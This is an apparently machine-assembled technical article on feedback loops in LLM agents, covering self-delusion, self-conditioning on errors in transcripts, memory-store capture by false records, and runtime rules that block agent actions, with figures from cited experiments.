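# Feedback Loops Between LLM Agents and the State They Observe, and Runtime Rules on Their Actions

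## How do an agent's actions change what it sees next?

A feedback loop occurs when the output of software built on a language model changes something the software later takes as input. Such loops became common once companies connected language models to files, databases and payment systems and let them act there over many steps. A coding assistant edits a file and reads it again an hour later. A support assistant marks a complaint as settled and reads that entry the next morning. If the edit or the entry was wrong, the software reads the error as if it were a fact. An operator can respond by keeping the software from acting at all, or by checking each action against rules while the software runs.

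### The agent and its cycle

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a continuation of it. By itself, it only writes text and keeps nothing from one request to the next. An agent is a language model running in a loop: the model chooses an action, another program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for the next choice. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The action is usually a tool call, a structured request that a program executes, such as a database query, a payment or a command to run a test. Engineers call the software around the model the harness, and *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the combination as Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness).

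The state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment in the systems the agent works on, whether or not the agent has looked at them. An observation is the part of the state, or the report of an action, that reaches the agent as text. An observation may not show the actual state. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command to turn off the lights. The lights go out with 90% probability, but there is a 10% chance that a network delay or system error leaves them on. An agent that receives only "command sent" has the same observation in both cases.

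The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action, including its own earlier outputs. A memory store holds records outside the context that the agent writes and later retrieves. It can be as simple as a file of notes. Anthropic describes a Claude agent that kept tallies over thousands of steps of a Pokémon game and reread its own notes after each context reset.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the agent's cycle as two equations, one for the action and one for the update of memory. Lin and colleagues add equations for the outside world. Joined, slightly simplified, and with the running transcript written out separately, they come to this:

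- $c_t = (h_t,\; o_t,\; R(M_t, o_t))$. The context at step $t$ consists of the transcript so far $h_t$ (the task, plus earlier actions and observations), the new observation $o_t$, and whatever the retrieval function $R$ fetches from the memory store $M_t$.
- $a_t = \pi(c_t)$. The model $\pi$ chooses an action from that context.
- $s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t)$. The action changes the state, with some chance involved, as with the lights.
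- $o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, a_t)$. Part of the new state comes back as the next observation.
- $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. The agent updates its store, which may mean adding a record, merging several, or deleting some.

The action $a_t$ affects the transcript $h_{t+1}$, the store $M_{t+1}$ and the state $s_{t+1}$. What the agent does next depends only on the context $c_{t+1}$. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude from this, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, that the model can correct itself only through the feedback that the harness puts into the context. A fact in the database doesn't help the model unless it reaches the context.

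### Three paths back to the model

The context is usually the shortest-lived of the three. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent software, says that every tool call, result and model message stays in the context from turn to turn within a session. A wrong statement made at the third step is therefore still in the text the model uses to choose its action at the thirtieth. When the context nears its size limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. The summary may omit the error, but in Anthropic's coding product the model itself writes the summary, so it can also keep the error and lose the evidence against it. Summaries can lose correct material too. Du gives the hypothetical example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives the first compression but is gone by the third. Closing the session normally removes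 the error, although resuming the session restores the full context. Few others are exposed to the error. Even a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts for a subtask, begins with a fresh conversation and sends back only its final answer.

A memory store keeps its contents between sessions, so an error in it persists too. How long the error lasts depends on whether the store allows entries to be removed. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies append-only stores, where records are never deleted. A wrong entry in such a store stays permanently, and later entries can only dilute it. Entries don't necessarily lose influence as they age. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, points out that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. *ConsistencyGate*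 (2026) calls the build-up of invented facts in a memory store "memory contamination" and reports measurements of it. If several agents or users share the store, a note from one can steer what another does.

Outside state lasts as long as the outside system keeps it. Ding and colleagues list messages, payments, files, database rows and tickets as effects that an agent does not fully control once it has committed them. Many cannot literally be undone. A refund can make up for a wrong payment, but somebody may already have acted on that payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any mechanism for rolling state back. Outside state also has the most possible readers, including colleagues, customers, auditors and other programs, and they may have no way of telling that an agent wrote what they are reading.

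When a loop closes inside a memory store, Chen and colleagues note, the remaining question is how a model reads records it wrote itself. The mathematics of a loop that closes through the world must also account for how the world responds. One mistake can travel through the transcript, the agent's notes and the world at once. Suppose an agent enters a wrong delivery date in a database. The date is then in the database row, the transcript holds the tool call that entered it, and the agent's notes may say that the date is settled. Correcting only the row leaves the error in the transcript and possibly in the notes.

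### Loops that correct errors

The same mechanism lets an agent find out that it was wrong. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the program and the test file. In the third, it edits the program and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The edit changed the state, and the second test run returned that change as an observation. This loop is useful because the results came from the test program rather than from the agent.

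Some designers deliberately build in such a check. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that works in long repeated cycles under a separate evaluator. The evaluator looks for outside evidence of progress, such as a saved change in version control or a live web page. If it finds none, it leaves a rejection file, which the agent must read first in the next cycle.

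It is unclear how much information about what went wrong helps an agent repair its code. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested a small code-writing model that controlled a simulated robot arm to lift and stack cubes. The model had up to five retries for each of 252 failed programs. Plain retries, with no feedback, recovered 68.3% of the failures, while retries with short instructions matched to the type of failure recovered 85.3%. Instructions meant for other types of failure recovered 86.1%, as did one fixed instruction per task. General advice about the task therefore seems to account for most of the gain, though the confidence intervals leave room for a difference of several points either way.

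Feedback can also be wrong. On a different task, where the arm had to hold a nut by its rim, the stock instruction to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. The simulator also made retries easier by restoring the original scene before each one. An agent working on a live database has to deal with whatever its last attempt left there.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs of coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The annotators saw no recovery after around step 12, and the first outward sign of trouble appeared at around step 16. In a typical failed run in this sample, the corrective signal therefore came too late. The annotators placed these points with hindsight, and the models date from 2025, so newer agents may well do better.

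### Loop gain

Whether a loop removes an error or enlarges it comes down, in the simplest case, to one number. The loop gain is the factor by which one passage round the loop multiplies an error. With an initial error $e_0$ and a constant gain $g$, the error after $n$ passages is

$$e_n = g^n e_0.$$

For a positive gain below 1 the error shrinks, and above 1 it grows. At exactly 1 it stays as it is.

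Suppose a purchasing agent orders one product for a shop every week. A database column holds the measured weekly sales, and the agent writes its demand forecast into the same column, perhaps to fill a cell before the till figures arrive. Nobody replaces the forecast afterwards, so the agent uses it as sales data when it forecasts the next week's demand. If true demand is steady at 100 units and the first forecast is 120, the data for the second forecast includes a figure that is 20 units too high.

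Suppose first that the agent gives the latest figure in the column a weight of 0.8 and the till receipts a weight of 0.2. The next forecast is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 100 = 116, so the error falls from 20 to 16. Another round reduces it to 12.8. Each round multiplies the error by the gain, 0.8, so after 14 rounds it is below one unit, even though nobody has noticed it.

Suppose the only change is that the agent reads any rise above the receipts as the start of a trend, and extends the rise by 30% before applying the same weights. The gain becomes 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, so the error grows from 20 to 20.8 and then to about 21.6. Ordinary variation in sales would hide changes of that size, but after 18 rounds the error has doubled.

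The gain here depends on how much of the forecast rests on the agent's own figures instead of fresh measurements, and on how much the agent's method amplifies a deviation in what it reads. A better model might help with the amplification. The share of the forecast that rests on the agent's own figures depends largely on the database layout. If forecasts and sales are in separate columns and the agent forecasts only from sales, the gain through this path is zero. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* offers a partial safeguard with its rule that the agent may add to its state records but never overwrite them. That would preserve what the tills reported, but it would not by itself stop an agent from mistaking a forecast for a sale.

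The example leaves out the possibility that overstocking leads the shop to cut its price, which would raise real sales towards the mistaken forecast. It also holds the gain constant, whereas Chen and colleagues found that a model's tendency to copy false records from its data store changes with how many of them it retrieves.

Delay limits how strong a correction can safely be. Zhang and colleagues define control lag as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and corrective action reaching the model. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) analyses delay in an idealised corrector, which at each step subtracts $\alpha$ times the error from an estimate that would otherwise stay constant. If the corrector uses the current error, the error shrinks towards zero for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 (above 1 the estimate overshoots, but by less each time). If it uses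 the error from five steps earlier, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.285 for the error to shrink towards zero.

Suppose the shop's forecast has been 20 units too high for some weeks and would stay that way if left alone. The manager then introduces a weekly check that removes half the error it finds. With current figures, the error falls to 10 units in the first week and 5 in the second. With figures five weeks old, the check keeps subtracting 10 units a week because it is still using the original error of 20. The forecast is correct in the second week, but by the sixth it is 40 units too low.

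### Two ways to respond

An operator can close off a return path or put a guard on it.

An advisory-only system can read the state and recommend actions but cannot change the state. In the shop, it would show the buyer a forecast of 120 but could not write to the sales column. Its earlier output could still return to it through its context and any notes it keeps, and a buyer who follows its advice may still change what it reads next. The restriction also holds only if the system's writing tools are blocked. In Anthropic's agent software, pre-approving only the reading tools lets them run without a permission prompt, but the agent can still use the writing tools if it gets permission. Blocking them takes a separate setting.

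Runtime enforcement means checking an agent's actions against explicit rules while it runs, with the power to block or change them. The program that does this is the enforcer, which papers also call a monitor, gate or guard. A rule for the shop might allow only the tills to write to the sales column. When the enforcer blocks an action, the agent observes the refusal. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

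## Why do a model's own earlier outputs mislead it?

An agent's context contains tool results and user messages, which bring in information from outside, and the model's own guesses, plans and earlier tool calls. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argued that a model trained only to predict text will mix the two up. After making a guess, it treats that guess as evidence about the thing it was guessing. They call this self-delusion.

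Their paper opens with an imagined conversation with a fast-food assistant. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the assistant answers cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu has tacos, not cheeseburgers. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it answers cheeseburgers. The first answer is still in the conversation, and the model processes it like a statement from someone who had seen the menu.

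### Watching an action and choosing one

Suppose a model learns to imitate doctors from records that show prescriptions and results but not diagnoses. Patients who are prescribed insulin probably have diabetes, so the model learns to infer diabetes from an insulin prescription. This inference is sound when a doctor wrote the prescription. Now suppose the model itself prescribes insulin without knowing the diagnosis. Its choice is not evidence about the patient's condition. If the model still infers diabetes from the prescription, it will assign diabetes a higher probability in its later predictions without any new evidence.

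In numbers, take two equally likely tasks. An expert who knows the task picks action A with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. For someone who sees the expert pick A, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{task 1} \mid A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

A model that doesn't know the task gives A a probability of 0.5, so its choice amounts to a coin toss. If the coin lands on A, the first task is exactly as likely as before:

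$$P(\text{task 1} \mid do(A)) = 0.5.$$

The do-operator marks a variable that somebody set, as opposed to one that somebody observed. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a lawn sprinkler. A running sprinkler is evidence about the season, because the season affects how long people run it. A person who turns the sprinkler on by hand learns nothing about the season, although the pavement gets just as slippery. The calculation changes in one place. Write $\theta$ for the hidden task, $a$ for the action and $o$ for its observed result:

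$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second line drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which links the action to the expert's knowledge. The result of the action still counts in full.

This difference affects the next choice. If the model assigns the first task a probability of 0.9, it expects the expert to pick A again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 if it still assigns the task a probability of 0.5. If the model also counts a second A as evidence, its probability for the first task rises to almost 0.99.

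Bad results don't necessarily correct this error. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.75 in the first task and 0.25 in the second, and the first attempt fails. Correct inference lowers the probability of the first task from 0.5 to 0.25. A model that also counts its own choice as evidence raises that probability to 0.9 when it picks A and lowers it only to 0.75 when A fails, so it is more confident than it was before the attempt. The choice multiplies the odds on the first task by nine and the failure divides them by three, so each failed attempt at A triples them.

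Ortega and colleagues ran a similar case with a gambling machine that has five arms, one of which pays out more often than the others. When past choices counted as evidence, one run pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 3 paid only five times and arm 1 was the best. Another run settled mostly on arm 2, and a third found the right arm. When past choices counted as interventions, all three runs tried several arms and ended mostly on arm 1. Six runs are only an illustration, but the pattern can be explained by the probabilities they used. With those probabilities, when choices count as evidence, even a losing pull doubles the odds that the pulled arm is the best one, relative to any other arm.

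### What the argument assumes

Self-delusion arises only when the expert's actions depended on a fact that the model cannot see. If the observations reveal that fact, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer. A coding agent that can read the whole program is therefore less prone to self-delusion than one working from a vague request. Ortega and colleagues accept that the effect could be negligible in many domains for this reason. More training data does not remove the effect, however, because the records are already accurate, and the mistake comes from applying them to actions that the expert did not take.

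The direction of cause also matters. An action is good evidence for a fact that it causes. For example, an agent that creates a file is right to expect the file to exist, provided the command worked.

Ortega and colleagues also proposed a training method, counterfactual teaching, that avoids the problem. The model picks an action and the episode continues. An expert who knows the task then reveals what they would have done instead, and the training penalises the model for giving that choice a low probability. Over many episodes the model meets histories in which its own actions were uninformative, and adjusts its predictions. The expert must be available during training. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough in general, because they can't show what would have followed an action the expert never took. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

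After the initial training on text, developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a program or a person scores them. Classical reinforcement learning avoids self-delusion because it never draws inferences from the agent's own actions. Nothing built into a language model prevents it from drawing such inferences. Scoring can discourage self-delusion where self-delusion lowers the score during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid it on histories unlike those in training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given model still has the problem.

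### Errors planted in the transcript

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's past mistakes affect its later work. The prompt pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

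Some of that is the ordinary accumulation of errors. If a model has a constant 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of having made no errors falls below one half at step 69. To test for another cause, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the runs went on. Accumulation alone would have left it level, because an earlier error doesn't directly make a later turn wrong.

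Accuracy might have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two effects, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they named self-conditioning.

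The experiment resembles the coin toss above because the experimenters planted the errors, so the errors contained no information about how difficult the next addition would be. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text predicts another error as the most likely continuation of a transcript full of errors, much as it picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. That fits the self-delusion argument if the hidden fact is how reliable the transcript's author is. The result shows that errors in the history cause more errors, but it doesn't prove this explanation.

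Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose.

Some models are trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long stretch of working, often called thinking, before each answer. In this task, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The paper suggests two explanations and does not choose between them. The training may reward getting the task right over continuing the text, or it may help that the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so that each turn starts without it. Asking an ordinary model to work step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models continued to self-condition when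 the experimenters gave them computer-generated working, although errors in such working are hard to control.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results? (2026)* offers a simple formula for errors that feed on one another. If $\bar q$ is the chance of failing a step after a clean history, and every expected earlier failure adds $c$ times its own probability to the next step, then the chance of failure at step $t$ is about

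$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

This is a loop gain of $1+c$. With a base rate of 1% and $c$ = 0.05, the chance of failure at step 50 is about 11%, and the expected number of errors over 50 steps is about 2.1 instead of 0.5. The paper presents the formula as a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit it to data. The formula also assumes that old errors never lose their influence, which is doubtful for an agent that can notice and correct them.

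### The fixes, and failures outside the laboratory

Sinha and colleagues prompted the models on every turn to verify their last total and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. This raised the Gemma 3 models' accuracy at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner, and performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers from Gemma 3 12B helped only a little.

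The same Gemma model stayed accurate for longer with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, and shorter windows worked better than longer ones. But the running-total task suits short windows unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the new word. An agent fifty steps into a repair job may need something it read at step three.

The task is also artificial because real agents choose among many possible actions, and several plans may be acceptable. For a rough idea of how common the problem is in more realistic work, the paper examines an existing collection of annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for runs in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed. It estimates that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and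 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. It cautions that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks. The percentages also describe only failed runs, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do. The analysis didn't test whether the runs would have succeeded with the earlier errors removed.

### Tests on newer models

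Work from 2026 mostly examines related effects rather than repeating the running-total test on newer models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) uses the same range of Qwen3 models and measures keeping count separately from handling the current item. The models wrote out a counter and increased it by one at each step, and this stayed reliable where the running total had failed. Inserting extra blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than the handling of individual items. Sinha and colleagues had similarly found that models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, but had trouble when they had to carry a total forward. For an agent, this is an argument for keeping totals and progress markers in a program and letting the model read them.

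*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions for which the conversation already contained a wrong answer. Either the user had suggested that answer or it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and nobody corrected it. The three large models lost 38% of their performance on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding, and their answers often repeated the mistake. As the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, performance fell by at least another 14%. The model was answering the same question again, so it could copy the old answer, which was not possible with a running total that changed on every turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed a small amount of thinking, so thinking may protect less well here than it did for Sinha and colleagues.

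The same paper gives the most direct evidence on training. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers did not fix the problem in the small models they trained. Adding conversations with made-up mistakes to the training improved performance after bad contexts by 43–60% over the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model to discount its earlier answers, but in these experiments it did so only when the training included wrong ones.

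Cleaning errors out of an agent's history, as the sliding window did by accident, can hurt its work if the errors remain in the state it acts on. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They collected 319 moments at which an agent had filled a slot in a planning grid with a wrong value. From each moment, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue with different versions of the history, while the grid kept the wrong value. They scored each run by the share of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, that held the right value at the end.

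| What the history contained | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original error, unedited | 50% |
| The error plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error plus a truthful note giving the right value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

In the grid task, the agent did worse with the cleaned history than with the untouched one, even though the cleaned history showed the correct value. In the running-total task, the transcript was the entire state, so cleaning it removed the error. In the grid, cleaning removed only the agent's evidence that something still needed repair. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss was in slots that the edit had not mentioned. Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism to explain that loss.

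Most of the note's benefit came from supplying the correct value. In a separate run, a note with only that value kept most of the gain, while the effect of a warning that only identified the incorrect entry was too uncertain to judge. Software that manages an agent's history will often detect a failure without having the correct value. Besides being true, the note differed from the false record in appearing as a message from the user rather than as the agent's own action. Pakhomov and colleagues cite earlier findings that older models catch an error more readily when it appears to be the user's rather than their own.

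A second experiment also changed the outside state. After an agent had written to a database, the experimenters showed the next model a receipt reporting either success or failure, and independently kept or undid the write. When the write was undone, the task completion rate was 28% with a false success receipt and 45% with a true failure receipt. When the write was kept, the rate was 49% with a true success receipt and 38% with a false failure receipt. Six further models mostly showed the same pattern, although it was not clear in GPT-4o mini. The two receipts differed in wording, which may explain some of the gap.

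### Crediting changes to whoever made them

An agent that works on live settings faces the coin-toss problem whenever it reads a setting it has changed. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in ordinary program code. The system uses language models to manage an Android phone's power consumption through 18 settings, such as brightness, refresh rate and location accuracy. It learns what users like from the settings they change by hand. Without some precaution, it could dim the screen, detect a dim screen five minutes later and record that the user prefers it dim.

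After carrying out its changes, PowerLens reads the settings back from the phone and stores them. At the start of the next cycle it reads them again and computes, for each setting $p$,

$$\Delta_p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma_{t_1}(p) \neq \sigma_{t_0}(p) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma_{t_0}$ is the stored state and $\sigma_{t_1}$ the current one. If PowerLens has lowered the brightness from 1600 to 1200, the stored value is 1200. Finding 1200 again produces no difference, and so no evidence about the user. Finding 1600 does produce one, and since none of the system's own actions explains it, PowerLens credits it to the user. It then leaves the brightness alone for the rest of the session in that app and logs the change as strong evidence of a preference. No language model takes part in the comparison, so a misleading transcript cannot distort it.

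In effect, the program drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$. It identifies the user's changes by elimination, so if another app or Android itself changes a setting between two cycles, the program can treat that change as the user's wish. Long-term memory raised the accuracy of the chosen settings from 71.4% to 81.7%, but this gain is for the whole memory system and doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison. The settings counted as correct came from a language model describing five invented users.

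PowerLens also turns its own actions into evidence of the user's preferences, because it treats a session in which the user changes nothing as mild approval. A learned preference becomes a stable rule when its confidence score passes 0.8. The score drops by 7% a day and rises by 0.08 for an uncontested adjustment, so a score of 0.8 loses 0.056 and gains 0.08. Under this formula, a rule at the threshold grows stronger each day the user leaves an adjustment alone, whether the user is content with the setting or hasn't noticed it.

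## What happens when an agent reads records it wrote itself?

Many agents save each finished task and what they did in a memory store, and a search program later adds the closest matches to the context as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They call this experience-following. It is roughly similar to self-conditioning, but it happens across sessions instead of within one context.

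### Imitating stored work

The experiments used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one predicts the path a self-driving car should take, and one names the type of attack in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. Only the rule for saving new work varied. One rule saved nothing, and another saved everything. Under a third, a language model judged each result and saved those it approved. The strictest rule stood in for a human reviewer by checking each result against the correct answer and saving only the good ones.

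| Rule for saving new work | Hospital records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Save everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Save what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Save what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. Errors may have carried over from one run to the next, or the new examples may have been poorer than the original ones. To test this, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent under each storage rule with a version that retrieved the same examples but with the agent's stored paths replaced by correct ones. The agent did worse with its own paths from the start. When it saved everything, or everything the language model approved, the gap widened as the tasks went on, as one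 would expect if retrieved errors shaped new runs that were then stored. Under the strictest rule, the gap closed, and the agent overtook the corrected version after about 2,000 tasks.

Bad examples also do harm without a feedback loop. When the experimenters added noise to the driving agent's store, which took in no new records, the agent's performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks. A feedback loop increases the harm by producing more bad examples.

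Deleting bad records helped only when the program choosing them was reliable. One deletion rule waited until the agent had used a record several times, then removed it if those tasks had gone badly on average. When results were checked against correct answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the language model judged what to save and what to delete, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The model had too little knowledge of the task and sometimes removed good examples.

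### A store with a single writer

Chen and colleagues studied a version of the loop simple enough to calculate. Each run concerns one invented fact, such as a made-up company's quarterly revenue of 28.35 million. A false version differs in one digit, for example 28.36 million. The store starts with ten records, nine of them false in the main experiment. At each of 150 steps, a program draws eight records at random, the agent answers a plain question about the fact, and the program adds the answer to the store as a new record. Records are never removed, and the prompt contains no warning about errors.

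One measured quantity, the copy function $\gamma(\varphi)$, describes the agent's contribution. It is the probability that the agent's answer is false when a share $\varphi$ of the eight retrieved records is false. For Gemma 3 27B, this probability was 10% with six false records, 93% with seven and practically 100% with eight.

Now let $f$ be the false share of the whole store and $n$ the number of records in it. Averaging $\gamma(\varphi)$ over all the draws that such a store can produce gives $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$, the probability that the next record is false. Before the next write the store holds $nf$ false records. Afterwards it holds $nf + \gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ on average, out of $n+1$. The expected change in the false share is therefore

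$$\frac{nf + \gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)}{n+1} - f = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n+1}.$$

Chen and colleagues write this as a continuous drift,

$$\dot f = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n}.$$

The false share tends to rise if the agent writes falsehoods more often than they occur in the store, and to fall if it writes them less often. An agent that copied one retrieved record at random would write falsehoods at the rate $f$, so the share would tend neither to rise nor to fall. Because of the denominator, each write changes the share less as the store grows. The formula for $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ treats the eight draws as independent, which is a rough approximation at the start, when the store has ten records and each retrieval leaves out only two.

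The false share also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the model. The one true record can never leave. After $t$ steps the store holds $10 + t$ records, of which at most $9 + t$ are false:

$$f \le \frac{9+t}{10+t}, \qquad \text{and at } t = 150, \quad f \le \frac{159}{160} \approx 0.994.$$

The nine original false records can't be removed either, so even an agent that wrote only true records would end with 9 false records out of 160, a share of about 0.056.

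### Two outcomes

The first 15 runs tested five models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on three invented facts. Eight runs ended with at most 31% of the store false, and the other seven with at least 51%. Four of those seven finished within two records of the ceiling. In a repeat with 44 new facts and 220 runs, 39 runs ended at or below 31%, 173 ended at or above 51%, and 8 ended in between. If the runs had been spread evenly, about 45 would have ended in between.

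The mean false share at the end of the 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of it, so an average describes such results badly. For example, in each of two runs of Gemma 3 27B on different invented facts, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. In one run, the model answered with the truth and went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150. In the other, it repeated the planted falsehood and went on to write it 146 times.

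Chen and colleagues call a run "captured" when more than half of its store is false at the end. They expected larger models to be captured in fewer than half of their runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was captured in all 20 and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Neither model is among the newest, and the researchers didn't test whether reasoning for longer before each answer would help.

Starting with mostly true records did not reliably prevent capture. Gemma was captured in 10 of 20 runs when only one of the ten initial records was false.

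A captured store still contains the truth, because records are never removed from it. If 90% of a large store is false, a draw of eight records still includes at least one true record 57% of the time. In a separate test, the experimenters repeated the draw and the question eight times for each store. When at least half of a store was false, the agent was 38 percentage points more likely to give the true answer at least once in eight tries than on a single try. A falling score on such a store can therefore mean that the agent's answers have become inconsistent, even though the store still holds the information.

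### Explanations that did not hold

The copy function predicts the outcomes fairly well if it is measured on enough facts. The experimenters replaced each model with a table of its copy rates and simulated the loop. With rates from the first three facts, the simulation predicted that Gemma would be captured in 9% of runs, but the real figure on the 44 new facts was 68%. With rates from those 44 facts, it predicted 61%. When the experimenters fitted the rates on half of the facts and predicted the other half, the predicted capture rates were still within about 8 percentage points of the real ones on average.

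It is less clear why the outcomes split in two. The direction in which the false share had moved after two steps correctly predicted the result in 12 of the first 15 runs, and the direction after 30 steps was no better a predictor. Chen and colleagues first attributed this to the factor $1/n$, which makes early writes count most. They withdrew that explanation after calculating how far the share could still move. Until step 49, a run can still reach either end of the range from any point, so $1/n$ alone can't determine the outcome at step two.

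A second explanation was that the split came from accumulated chance. A larger initial store should then have made the outcomes more alike, because each random step would move the share less. Going from 10 to 80 initial records should have reduced the spread by a factor of 2.83, but the spread fell by a factor of only 1.07. The near-even split of the first 15 runs also disappeared with more facts, as did an apparent link between how often a model copied falsehoods early on and how often it was captured.

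According to the paper, it is still unexplained why successive answers from the same store are so strongly related. One possible explanation is differences between the invented facts. In the 220 runs, the choice of fact accounted for about 58% of the variation in the final false share, and the choice of model for only 6%. In a related experiment with nine facts, all five models ended with mostly false stores on four of the facts and mostly true stores on the other five.

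A model also can't tell which of two invented figures is correct, so something else must explain why Gemma tended to write the correct one when six of eight records contradicted it. Perhaps models are more likely to write one of the two numbers for reasons unrelated to its truth, and the store fills up with that number. That would explain why the result is visible so early and why a larger initial store hardly changes it. The outcome would also be less random than the two peaks suggest.

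### Four attempts to steer the store

Chen and colleagues then tested four ways of keeping the store accurate, fixing the criteria for success before they collected the data.

The first was to add 15 records known to be true, either at the start, at regular intervals or at the end. With early corrections, 20% of runs were captured, compared with 33% with evenly spaced corrections, 40% with late ones and 47% with none. Early corrections helped more because a true record lowers the share of false records more when the store is small. Adding one to a store of ten multiplies that share by 10/11, a drop of about 9%, while adding one to a store of 150 lowers it by less than 1%.

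The order was the same in a larger experiment with 45 corrections and 44 facts, but the percentages above come from only three facts. With 44 facts, 79% of runs without corrections were captured, compared with 47% with three facts. Early correction also requires someone to know the truth by then.

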